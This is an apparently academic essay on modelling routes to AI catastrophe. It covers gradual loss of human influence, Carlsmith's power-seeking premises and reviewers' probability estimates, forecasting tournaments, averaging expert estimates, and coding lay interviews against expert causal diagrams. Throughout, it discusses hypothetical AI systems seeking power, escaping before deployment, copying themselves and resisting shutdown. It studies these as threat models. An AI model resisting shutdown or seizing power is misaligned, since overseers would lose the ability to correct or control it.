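*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control. In it, more capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. The flowchart is easy to follow, but it reduces the theory to a chain of economic events, and several features of gradual routes don't fit such a chain.

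| Feature | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Less influence over politics means weaker protections, and so still less influence | The arrows lead back to where they started |
| Quantity that drifts | Voters' influence falls slightly every year | A yes-or-no node needs a cut-off |
| No single moment of failure | People grow richer while losing control | There is no obvious event to put at the end |
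| Many actors, none at fault | Each company automates because its rivals do | There is no villain or faulty machine to draw |
| Cause that is also an effect | Rivalry between states speeds up military AI, which increases the rivalry | The arrow could point either way |

Whether anyone is at fault is partly a matter of opinion. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, takes "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. An interviewee might describe a structural process but blame greedy executives for it. An analyst should code the causes the interviewee gives, such as companies automating to keep up with rivals, and record the blame separately.

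### A risk with no decisive year

It is possible to represent a long period of danger without choosing a date for the disaster. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that humanity irreversibly loses its influence, provided it hasn't already done so. The chance of avoiding this for 30 years is:

0.98³⁰ = 0.545, or about 55 per cent

The chance of loss over the whole period is therefore about 45 per cent, although no single year contributes more than 2 percentage points. The thirtieth year contributes only 1.1 points, because in many possible futures the loss has already happened by then. Someone who asked each January whether the loss would happen that year could reasonably answer "probably not" all 30 times.

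The yearly risk may not stay the same. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual actions by AI systems. Each action has a small chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, so the total risk rises as AI systems take more actions. If the number of actions per year doubled after 15 years, the yearly risk would rise to about 4 per cent, and the chance of avoiding the loss for all 30 years would fall to 40 per cent.

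Disagreement about the yearly risk matters too. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero every year or 4 per cent every year. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of avoiding the loss is about 65 per cent, because there is no danger in half the cases.

A diagram can include this risk as a single node, "irreversible loss within 30 years". The calculation then spreads the risk over time, but it still assumes that the loss, if it happens, happens in one particular year, even though nobody can predict which. Representing the gradual change that Christiano describes requires a quantity that can rise or fall.

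### Unrolling a loop

In a simple loop, relying on AI reduces people's influence, and people with less influence are less able to prevent further reliance. Suppose reliance and influence are each measured on an invented scale from 0 to 100. Every ten years, reliance rises by 100 minus the level of influence, and influence falls by half the level of reliance.

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
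| Reliance on AI | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Human influence | 90 | 80 | 65 |

Reliance in 2040, for example, is 20 + (100 − 90) = 30, and influence in 2050 is 80 − 30/2 = 65. Reliance and influence both change more in the second decade than in the first, even though the rules stay the same.

With one node for each quantity, the arrows would run in a circle. With a node for each quantity at each date, there are six nodes and these arrows:

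- from "reliance in 2030" and "influence in 2030" to "reliance in 2040" and "influence in 2040"
- from "reliance in 2040" and "influence in 2040" to "reliance in 2050" and "influence in 2050"

Every arrow now points to a later date, so no path can return to its starting node. The loop has become a path from reliance in 2030 to influence in 2040 to reliance in 2050. The example needs three dates because a diagram with only two would show reliance and influence affecting each other, but no path from reliance to influence and back.

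Now suppose that people respond to lost influence by cutting their reliance on AI by the same number of points. Reliance falls to 10 in 2040 and to zero in 2050, and influence levels off at 75. The nodes and arrows are the same as before. Jedlička could therefore agree with Kulveit and colleagues on every arrow and still expect the opposite outcome, so the diagram must also show whether each arrow stands for a positive or negative effect.

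The main drawback of unrolling is the number of nodes it creates. Copying ten quantities for every decade from 2030 to 2100 would make 80 nodes. Interviewees rarely date each step of a story, so an analyst would often have to guess which copy a remark belongs to.

### Other ways to draw them, and how each would score the interviewee

**Loop diagrams** use one node for each quantity and allow the arrows to form a circle. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces change, as when reliance reduces influence and lower influence increases reliance. A loop with an odd number counteracts change, as when reliance reduces influence, lower influence increases resistance, and resistance reduces reliance. Loop diagrams are compact, but they have no probabilities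 and can't show which loop will be stronger.

**Stock-and-flow simulations** track how inflows and outflows change a quantity such as people's influence. People lose influence when they hand decisions to AI and regain it when they take decisions back. The simulation shows that influence can keep falling after handovers slow down, as long as people take back fewer decisions than they hand over. Park and colleagues' model is similar. But a simulation needs a number for every rate, and nobody has data for most of these rates.

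**A threshold node**, such as "human influence is no longer recoverable", gives a slow process a definite outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment suggests giving this node two parents, lost influence and the lack of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone isn't enough. The node doesn't show how people reached that point, and it may be impossible to tell when they have. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Still, a threshold is compatible with Christiano's point that people may never agree that things have gone wrong, since they could pass it without knowing.

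**Background conditions** are nodes, such as competition, that make every other route more dangerous. They suit the pressures behind the Uber crash, but a diagram that represents structural causes only this way does not show slow disempowerment as a separate route.

The choice affects how an analyst would score the woman who expects people to lean on AI more every year, with no robot war.

| Drawing | How her account would score |
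|---|---|
| Takeover routes only | She seems to have missed the danger, because she rejects the only route in the diagram |
| A copy for each period | She matches the growth in reliance, but the analyst has to guess the dates and may count unmentioned periods as gaps |
| Loop diagram | She matches growing reliance, and the whole loop if she adds that dependence makes it harder to resist relying on AI further |
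| Stock and flow | She matches the direction of change, but says nothing about the rates |
| Threshold node | She matches it only if she means that people could never regain their influence |
| Background conditions only | She seems to have stopped halfway, because she describes no attack or takeover |

A loop diagram that ends in a threshold node is the best choice for comparing lay accounts. It has a place for each part of a respondent's story and doesn't require dates or rates that a respondent would have no reason to mention. Researchers can unroll the loop over three periods to check the arrows with experts, then use the original loop for coding. The diagram should also keep the arrows from competition to the other routes.

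Her account leaves unclear whether people could still change how the AI is used, or stop relying on it, if they wanted to. The interviewer should ask, because people already can't manage without electricity and few would call that a catastrophe. If she says people could still make these changes, she has described dependence but not permanent disempowerment.

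## Testing whether experts share causes while differing on probabilities

An expert reference model can work even if experts differ about how likely a catastrophe is, as long as they agree on which factors matter and how those factors connect. For example, Jedlička could share a diagram with Kulveit and colleagues and still expect the opposite outcome. Anyone building such a model hopes that most disagreements about AI risk are of this kind.

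Three imaginary experts illustrate the difference. Each estimates the chance that AI systems take power from people after an early failure, once assuming a weak government response and once assuming a strong one. All three think the two responses are equally likely.

| | Weak response | Strong response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Ben | 6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Carla | 35% | 35% | 35% |

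Ana's average is ten times Ben's, but both draw an arrow from the governments' response to the loss of power. Carla's average is the same as Ana's, but she draws no arrow because she thinks governments can't affect the outcome. If an interviewee says, "It'll be fine if governments step in," Ana and Ben recognise the cause, while Carla thinks the interviewee is mistaken. Most published estimates are like the last column, so readers can't tell from them which experts share a diagram.

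### What Carlsmith's reviewers estimated

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and a forecaster, for their probabilities for Carlsmith's premises. Good Judgment's superforecasters also answered, first alone and then as a team, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Some reviewers estimated the overall risk separately instead of multiplying the probabilities of the premises.

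| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Harmful power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | none given | 95% (without assuming incentives) | 95% for the last three together | | | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
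| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
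| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (may have misread the premise) | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Reviewers who used Carlsmith's own wording gave estimates for alignment difficulty ranging from 0.1 to 80 per cent.

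Some pairs of reviewers resemble Ana and Ben. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's only because he gave lower figures for the other three premises. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, however, both put the overall risk at 2 per cent while holding nearly opposite views. Wallace doubted that the systems would be feasible by 2070 but thought harmful power-seeking almost certain if the earlier premises held, while the anonymous reviewer thought feasibility likely and harmful power-seeking unlikely.

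### Reviewers who changed the structure

We can learn more about the reviewers' diagrams from their comments than from their numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument instead of the six-premise one. His figures multiply to 77 per cent, which he thought too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen without meeting all the conditions, for example if a dangerous system escaped before anyone had chosen to deploy it. Lifland wanted to start from the conditions for survival. The second anonymous reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and objected that the argument leaves out the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and from misalignment.

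Other reviewers used the chain but asked for more factors or links:

- Nanda wanted warning shots to be a separate variable, and more attention to developers' biases.
- Levinstein wanted more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and on people handing over power voluntarily.
- Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer suggested that developers may need to understand or control an AI's goals before they can make it very capable. A diagram would show this as an arrow from "developers can control what AI aims for" to "capable planning systems are feasible".

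Most of these requests add to Carlsmith's account without contradicting it, which gives some support to the idea of a shared model. But the reviewers with the lowest and highest estimates disagree about the central link from an AI's goals to power-seeking. One of the mathematical models Thorstad criticises is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how an AI's power over people grows as it gets better at thinking, though both accept that it does. Soares expects a sudden jump, because an AI that could fully design microscopic machines might use them to kill everyone, but one that got 90 per cent of the way through the design wouldn't have 90 per cent of that power. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and took time to improve enough to cross the Atlantic. If power grows gradually, people have time to notice and respond, so Carlsmith's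 diagram needs nodes for their responses that Soares could largely leave out.

### Where the superforecasters part from Carlsmith

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely overall than Carlsmith did, with medians that multiply to 42 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for his figures. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5 per cent and his figures to 25 per cent. (Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, since all six multiply to 0.2 per cent, while the group's direct estimate was 1 per cent.) The superforecasters' lower total therefore comes entirely from what they expect to happen after developers have built systems that are hard to align.

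Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each consideration, not which considerations are relevant. If he is right, he and the superforecasters could share a causal diagram. The medians can't confirm this, because two forecasters who both give disempowerment 5 per cent could still draw different diagrams. One might expect governments to intervene, while the other might think AI systems would be helpless without people to maintain their hardware. The gap between 40 and 95 per cent on the catastrophe premise may have little to do with causes, since that premise is partly a value judgement.

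### What eight weeks of argument revealed

Experts may only seem to disagree about causes because they haven't heard one another's reasons. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. They found that neither side materially changed the other's views, but one participant later said that their group did hardly any arguing.

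The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists referred by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

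The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100,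 with the sceptics at 90 per cent and the concerned group at 88 per cent.

The groups disagreed more about four longer-term matters:

- how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how difficult it will remain to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This difference helps explain why their forecasts were closer together for a thousand-year horizon. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over many centuries.

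All four matters could be nodes in a diagram that both groups use, which supports the hope for a shared model. But the groups differed in which discoveries would change their minds. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. If findings about alignment would hardly affect a sceptic's forecast, the path from alignment to catastrophe may be weak or missing in her diagram. Or she may accept the path but already feel sure what the findings will be. We can't tell from the forecasts which explanation is right, because nobody asked the participants which causal links they accept.

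### Disagreements about causes on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for causes directly by analysing what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast between 2018 and early 2026. Two language models separately broke down each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

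The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers. In 7,526 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models searched these pairs for incompatible claims and picked out the "root" disagreements, meaning those that didn't depend on another disagreement in the same pair.

| Type of claim | Average share of root disagreements | Average share of all premises |
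|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition (the remainder) | 4.1% | 5.5% |

In one pair, Yann LeCun argues that people's AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam, and that discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy answers that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable. One of their root disagreements is whether many good AI systems could let people recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun's causal diagram would have an arrow from "many good AI systems" to "people recover", and Yampolskiy's presumably wouldn't. An interviewee who says, "Our AIs will protect us from the bad ones," would match LeCun's diagram and contradict Yampolskiy's.

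The study makes it less likely that experts share a causal diagram, since causal claims were the largest source of root disagreement. This also fits Field's survey, in which groups of experts differed most about whether people can always switch AI off. But the 40 per cent figure is the share of disagreements that were about causal claims, so experts could still accept 50 of the diagram's arrows and repeatedly argue about the same five.

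Some of the claims that the models labelled causal would not be arrows, either. Yampolskiy, for example, claimed that guaranteeing permanent AI safety is equivalent to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, which is an analogy for how hard the task is. Speakers also left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and the models inferred them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this was a check on the extraction, and the 40 per cent figure also depends on how the models matched and labelled the disagreements.

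Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments on each side by causal mechanism. The most common pessimistic mechanism, described by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for people. Several optimists replied that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. They would remove the arrow from "AI becomes very capable" to "AI pursues aims of its own", on which much of the misalignment branch depends.

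### Averaging numbers that differ this much

Researchers may still want to report probabilities beside the diagram, and the result can depend heavily on how they average them. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions. For each condition, half the experts say 10 per cent and half say 90 per cent, so the average is 50 per cent. If we draw one answer at random for each condition and multiply the two, the result is equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent. The mean is 25 per cent, the same as if every expert had said 50 per cent for both, but the median is only 9 per cent. In a chain like this, spreading the answers further apart lowers the median while the mean stays the same.

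Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used this effect to argue that the risk is probably low. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities in a version of Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI is invented. Their average answers multiply to 18.7 per cent. Bates then had a computer draw one person's answer at random for each premise and multiply the answers, 5,000 times over. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 were 50 per cent or more. The headline figure of 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down much more than they would an ordinary mean.

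One reader replied with a hypothetical bet. Suppose the probability of an event is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The event happens 25 per cent of the time, so the bet earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds puts the probability at about 9 per cent, which makes the bet appear to lose $11 on average. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe similarly needs the ordinary mean. Bates answered that a geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, and that the whole distribution matters more than any single figure.

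The low median isn't a good reason to feel safe, although Bates is right about the distribution. If the two conditions in the first example were requirements for survival, the same arithmetic would give a median survival chance of 9 per cent. Greater disagreement would then seem to make catastrophe more likely, even though only the wording of the argument had changed.

Random mixing can also distort the mean. For any two quantities *x* and *y*:

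mean of *xy* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

The covariance is zero if the answers are independent, and positive if people who give a high answer to one question tend to do the same on the other. If half the experts say 90 per cent to both questions and the other half say 10 per cent to both, the product is either 81 or 1 per cent. Its mean is 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the answers were independent.

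Carlsmith's reviewers who gave higher probabilities to one premise tended to give higher probabilities to the others. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first gives nine products, with a mean of 11.2 per cent and a median of 3.5 per cent. Bates drew the answer to each premise from a different person, which removes this tendency.

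A researcher should therefore keep each expert's answers together, publish the whole range, and use the mean if a decision requires a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong it is that the risk won't. This would distinguish an expert who says 50 per cent because there is strong evidence on both sides from one who says it because there is hardly any evidence.

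### Asking experts for arrows

None of these studies asked experts to draw the causes of catastrophe, so a researcher should do that before relying on a shared diagram. Koçak and colleagues describe earlier research in other fields that used "cognitive maps", drawings of what a person believes causes what, to compare the members of a management team and the parties to environmental conflicts.

In one possible test, each expert receives the same list of nodes with definitions, adds any that are missing, and draws arrows between them without seeing anyone else's drawing. The researcher then pools the arrows and asks every expert about each one: "Suppose someone changed this factor and left everything else alone. Would the other factor become more likely, less likely or neither?" The experts can also answer "I don't know", and they give no probabilities at any stage.

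Both stages are necessary. An expert may leave out an arrow because she didn't think of it, and the rating stage shows whether she rejects it. But people may agree too readily with a list of plausible arrows, so the list should include a few that nobody is likely to believe. The instructions should also limit ratings to direct effects. Otherwise, experts who think competition leads to catastrophe through poor testing may mark an extra arrow straight from competition to catastrophe.

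The list should include the links that already seem to divide experts, such as those from AI's goals to power-seeking and from good AI systems to recovery. The 70 mechanisms for existential risk that Koçak and colleagues collected would supply many more.

Counting how often two experts agree on whether an arrow belongs in the diagram would overstate their overlap, because any sensible diagram leaves out most possible arrows. With 20 nodes there are 380 possible arrows. If two experts each drew 40 of them at random, they would agree on about 81 per cent of the 380, mostly because neither had drawn the arrow. A better measure of overlap is the number of arrows both experts drew divided by the number that at least one of them drew. This would be about 6 per cent for the random drawings and 60 per cent if the experts had 30 of their 40 arrows in common.

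The researcher can then compare the overlap between pairs of experts on the same side with the overlap between a concerned expert and a sceptic. Suppose pairs on the same side overlap by 60 per cent on average. If mixed pairs overlap about as much, the two sides mostly share a diagram and differ in their probabilities. If mixed pairs overlap by only 30 per cent, the sides believe in different causes. Low overlap in both kinds of pair would mean that even experts with similar estimates fear different things.

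The ratings then show which arrows are responsible. Under the one-fifth rule suggested earlier, three rejections would make an arrow disputed in groups of 11, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, so one person misreading a definition could change the label. The researcher should ask experts to explain each rejection before marking the arrow as disputed. If only a few arrows are disputed, a single diagram will work. If most of the arrows on every route to catastrophe are disputed, the researcher would do better to draw a separate diagram for each side and compare each interview with both.

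## Comparing lay interviews with the expert diagram

Once a panel has settled which arrows it agrees on, a researcher can ask the public about the same causes. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of lay causal accounts of AI catastrophe with an expert diagram. The nearest studies measure how likely or frightening people find certain outcomes, or what AI reminds them of, but not which causes they think lead to which effects.

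### What studies of the public have measured

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. (The abstract gives the first figure as 1,110, but the team recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100.) Each participant rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The table shows average ratings of likelihood and personal risk on a scale from −100 to +100, so the likelihood ratings are not probabilities.

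| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

Experts rated criminal misuse and AI-directed warfare as more likely and riskier than the public did. The public gave higher ratings than experts to the statements about AI escaping control or turning against people.

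On average, the public leaned towards expecting a loss of control and against expecting the destruction of humanity. People may think that humanity would survive a loss of control, or that its destruction would take longer than ten years. We can hardly tell from these ratings how people connect the two outcomes, because few participants rated both statements. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from 71, so we would expect about 46 members of the public and five experts to have rated both.

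The risk ratings are also hard to interpret. Both groups rated the destruction of humanity, which would presumably kill them, as less of a personal risk than criminal misuse. They probably rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, so the ratings mix severity with likelihood. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures quick emotional reactions but not the motives behind them. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that the fieldwork took place in early 2023, amid heavy news coverage of the first popular chatbots, and that the team wants to follow up with interviews.

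Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*. Both groups said that AI reflects the values and biases of the people who make it, and both criticised development for profit. But the interviews were about AI in general, so they don't provide accounts of how a catastrophe would happen.

More recent studies have collected open answers from much larger samples. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng and Niederhoffer, 2025) gathered over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans and found 20 dominant ones. A metaphor doesn't specify a cause, since someone who calls AI a thief could mean that it takes jobs, artists' work or control. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorted the fears of the American public and of prominent people in AI by theme. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gave 960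 Americans scenarios in which AI fails. Participants named a wide range of risks, but the scenarios had already supplied the initial failure.

Films supply some of the public's ideas about AI. According to an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a notable share of open-ended survey answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. An analyst shouldn't dismiss such answers as fantasy. In *2001*, a ship's computer kills crew members after learning they may disconnect it, and many safety researchers take resistance to shutdown seriously. An interviewer can ask which part of the film the person has in mind.

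Politics may be just as important. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They suggest that most people see AI as one of several forces making life less stable, rather than as a problem in itself. This is the lead organisation's interpretation of attitudes, not a measurement of causal beliefs, and the organisation campaigns for public action on AI. Still, interviewers should expect to hear about greedy companies and untrustworthy governments as well as machines.

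### Eliciting an account without supplying it

*Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (Doyle et al., 2024) is a good guide to such interviews. The researchers asked 31 people in New Zealand where uncertainty in the science of natural hazards comes from. They didn't define uncertainty, so as not to influence the answers. Participants wrote their ideas on sticky notes, grouped the notes, named the groups if they wished and drew any connections they saw. If participants struggled to begin, the researchers also asked what might increase or decrease uncertainty.

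| Average per person | Notes | Groups | Links drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (10) | 22.3 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Some training or work in science (10) | 21.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Scientists (11) | 18.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

Lay people wrote more notes than scientists but drew about a third as many links. A scientist's note tended to cover several ideas or a more complex one, so the number of notes doesn't measure who had more ideas. Four of the ten lay people said their groups were "all related" without drawing every line, and no one in the recordings denied a link they hadn't drawn, so lay people may have believed in as many links as scientists did. The researchers had to infer some of the lines from what people said when they combined the lay drawings into a single map.

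The lay participants also did not explain what their lines meant, so Doyle and colleagues could not treat them as causal. Someone interviewing people about AI should ask what each line means. If a person connects "greedy companies" to "AI gets out of control", the interviewer can ask whether AI would still get out of control if companies stopped being greedy.

Giving people a half-finished map or a ready-made set of nodes would produce more links, but some of them would come from the researcher. An interview about AI should therefore start as openly as possible, for example with "What comes to mind when you think about AI and the future?" The interviewer can then ask whether any of it could end very badly for people in general. Follow-up questions such as "How would that happen?" and "What would make that less likely?" draw out more of the person's account without introducing the researcher's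 ideas.

The interviewer ends with prompts from the expert diagram, using neutral words to ask about each main cause that hasn't come up (for example, "Does competition between companies make any difference?"). As in the experts' list of arrows, a few prompts should describe causes that nobody on the panel believes in. The interviewer can still let the conversation guide the order of the questions. Jensen and colleagues skipped questions that a participant had already answered.

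### Coding the transcript

The analyst then compares the account with the diagram in five steps:

1. Split the transcript into causal statements, each with one cause and one effect. "They'll cut corners and then it'll get loose" contains two: something leads companies to cut corners, and cutting corners lets AI escape control.
2. Record whether the interviewee volunteered each statement or only agreed with a prompt.
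3. Match the cause and the effect to nodes, and the link between them to an arrow. Note whether more of the cause means more or less of the effect.
4. Code the statement as matching the diagram, contradicting it, having no place in it or being too vague to code.
5. List the nodes and arrows that the interviewee never mentioned. Keep a separate list of those she rejected when the interviewer asked about them.

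The two lists in the last step must stay separate because people may believe things they don't mention. Even practised speakers leave a lot out. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76 per cent of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest hadn't stated. An interviewer can ask about such premises, but someone working from old recordings has to guess them.

The analyst should also separate forecasts from causal beliefs. "Governments will step in" combines a causal belief, that governments can reduce the danger, with a prediction that they will act. An expert may share the causal belief but expect governments to do nothing.

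Statements that don't fit anywhere in the diagram may reveal a gap in the experts' knowledge. In the New Zealand study, only the lay group's map had a separate node for trust. If people worried about AI keep saying that companies would hide a failed safety test, the panel should consider adding a node for concealment. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend bringing in more scientists when the team lacks the expertise for such an addition.

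### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should code the interviews separately, after practising on transcripts that won't count towards the result. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent, two coders first worked through the same 40 passages and revised their instructions wherever they had disagreed. They then coded 200 new passages, each shown with the two before it for context. For causal diagrams, the coders should also agree on how to split the transcript into statements before matching them to the diagram, so that both code the same list.

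The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people sorted 200 open answers into two categories with a kappa of 0.83. For the 100 answers chosen at random, kappa was 0.80, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.96. A hundred answers can therefore be too few to estimate agreement precisely, even with only two categories. A language model coded the same random answers and agreed less well with the two people, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.66.

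Kappa can be misleadingly low for rare codes, and most arrows in a large diagram will be rare. Suppose two coders each assign 10 of 200 statements to the arrow from "AI resists shutdown" to "people lose control", with five statements in common. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5 per cent, so kappa is only 0.47.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* had this problem with its two rarest codes and also reported a version of kappa adjusted for rarity. In the example, the adjusted figure is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, which seems too high, since the coders agreed on only five of the 15 statements for which at least one of them used the arrow. The researcher should report those counts for each arrow along with kappa, and merge arrows that coders can't tell apart.

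### Deciding what counts as an error

The coders shouldn't know which arrows the experts dispute, so that the coders' own opinions about AI don't affect the matching. Afterwards, the researcher marks each arrow as agreed or disputed by applying the one-fifth rule to the panel's ratings. The researcher labels a disputed arrow "held by one school" if most experts in one school accept it and most in the other reject it.

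An interviewee makes an error only if she contradicts an arrow the experts agree on, or asserts a link that nearly all of them rejected when asked about it. If she accepts or denies any other arrow, she is taking a side in a disagreement among the experts. If she mentions a link the panel never considered, the researcher has to ask the panel about it before scoring it.

### One interview scored against three diagrams

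Suppose a woman gives this invented account:

"The companies are racing, so they'll cut corners. One day AI will want revenge for how we've treated it. Or some terrorist will get it to design a virus. Mostly, though, we'll forget how to do things ourselves, and then we'll be stuck with it for good. If it goes wrong, someone can just switch it off. And there'll be a smaller disaster first, so governments will step in."

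The table codes her account against Carlsmith's six premises, the MTAIR diagram and a combined diagram. The combined diagram redraws Carlsmith's steps as causes and adds misuse and a loop for growing reliance on AI. Its scores are based on an invented panel that agrees about competition, terrorism and government action, rejects revenge as a cause, and is divided about shutdown and whether people could reverse their dependence on AI.

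| Statement | Carlsmith's premises | MTAIR | Combined diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race and cut corners | Match: incentives | Match: competition | Match: competition weakens precautions |
| AI will want revenge | Match: harmful power-seeking | Match: aims in conflict with humanity's | Error: experts reject this cause |
| A terrorist uses AI to design a virus | No place | No place | Match: misuse |
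| We forget how to do things and are stuck | No place | Match: dependence on AI | Takes a side |
| Someone can just switch it off | Contradicts disempowerment | Match: people correct faults in time | Takes a side |
| Governments step in after a smaller disaster | Contradicts disempowerment | Match: governments help stop a takeover | Match: response to early failures |
| **Total** | 2 matches, 2 contradictions, 2 with no place | 5 matches, 1 with no place | 3 matches, 1 error, 2 taking a side |

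Judged against Carlsmith's premises, she seems wrong about both shutdown and governments. But Carlsmith also thought that people would probably contain the problem, even after a trillion dollars of damage. An analyst who treats each premise as an expert belief would have to mark Carlsmith wrong too. MTAIR avoids this because its nodes allow either answer.

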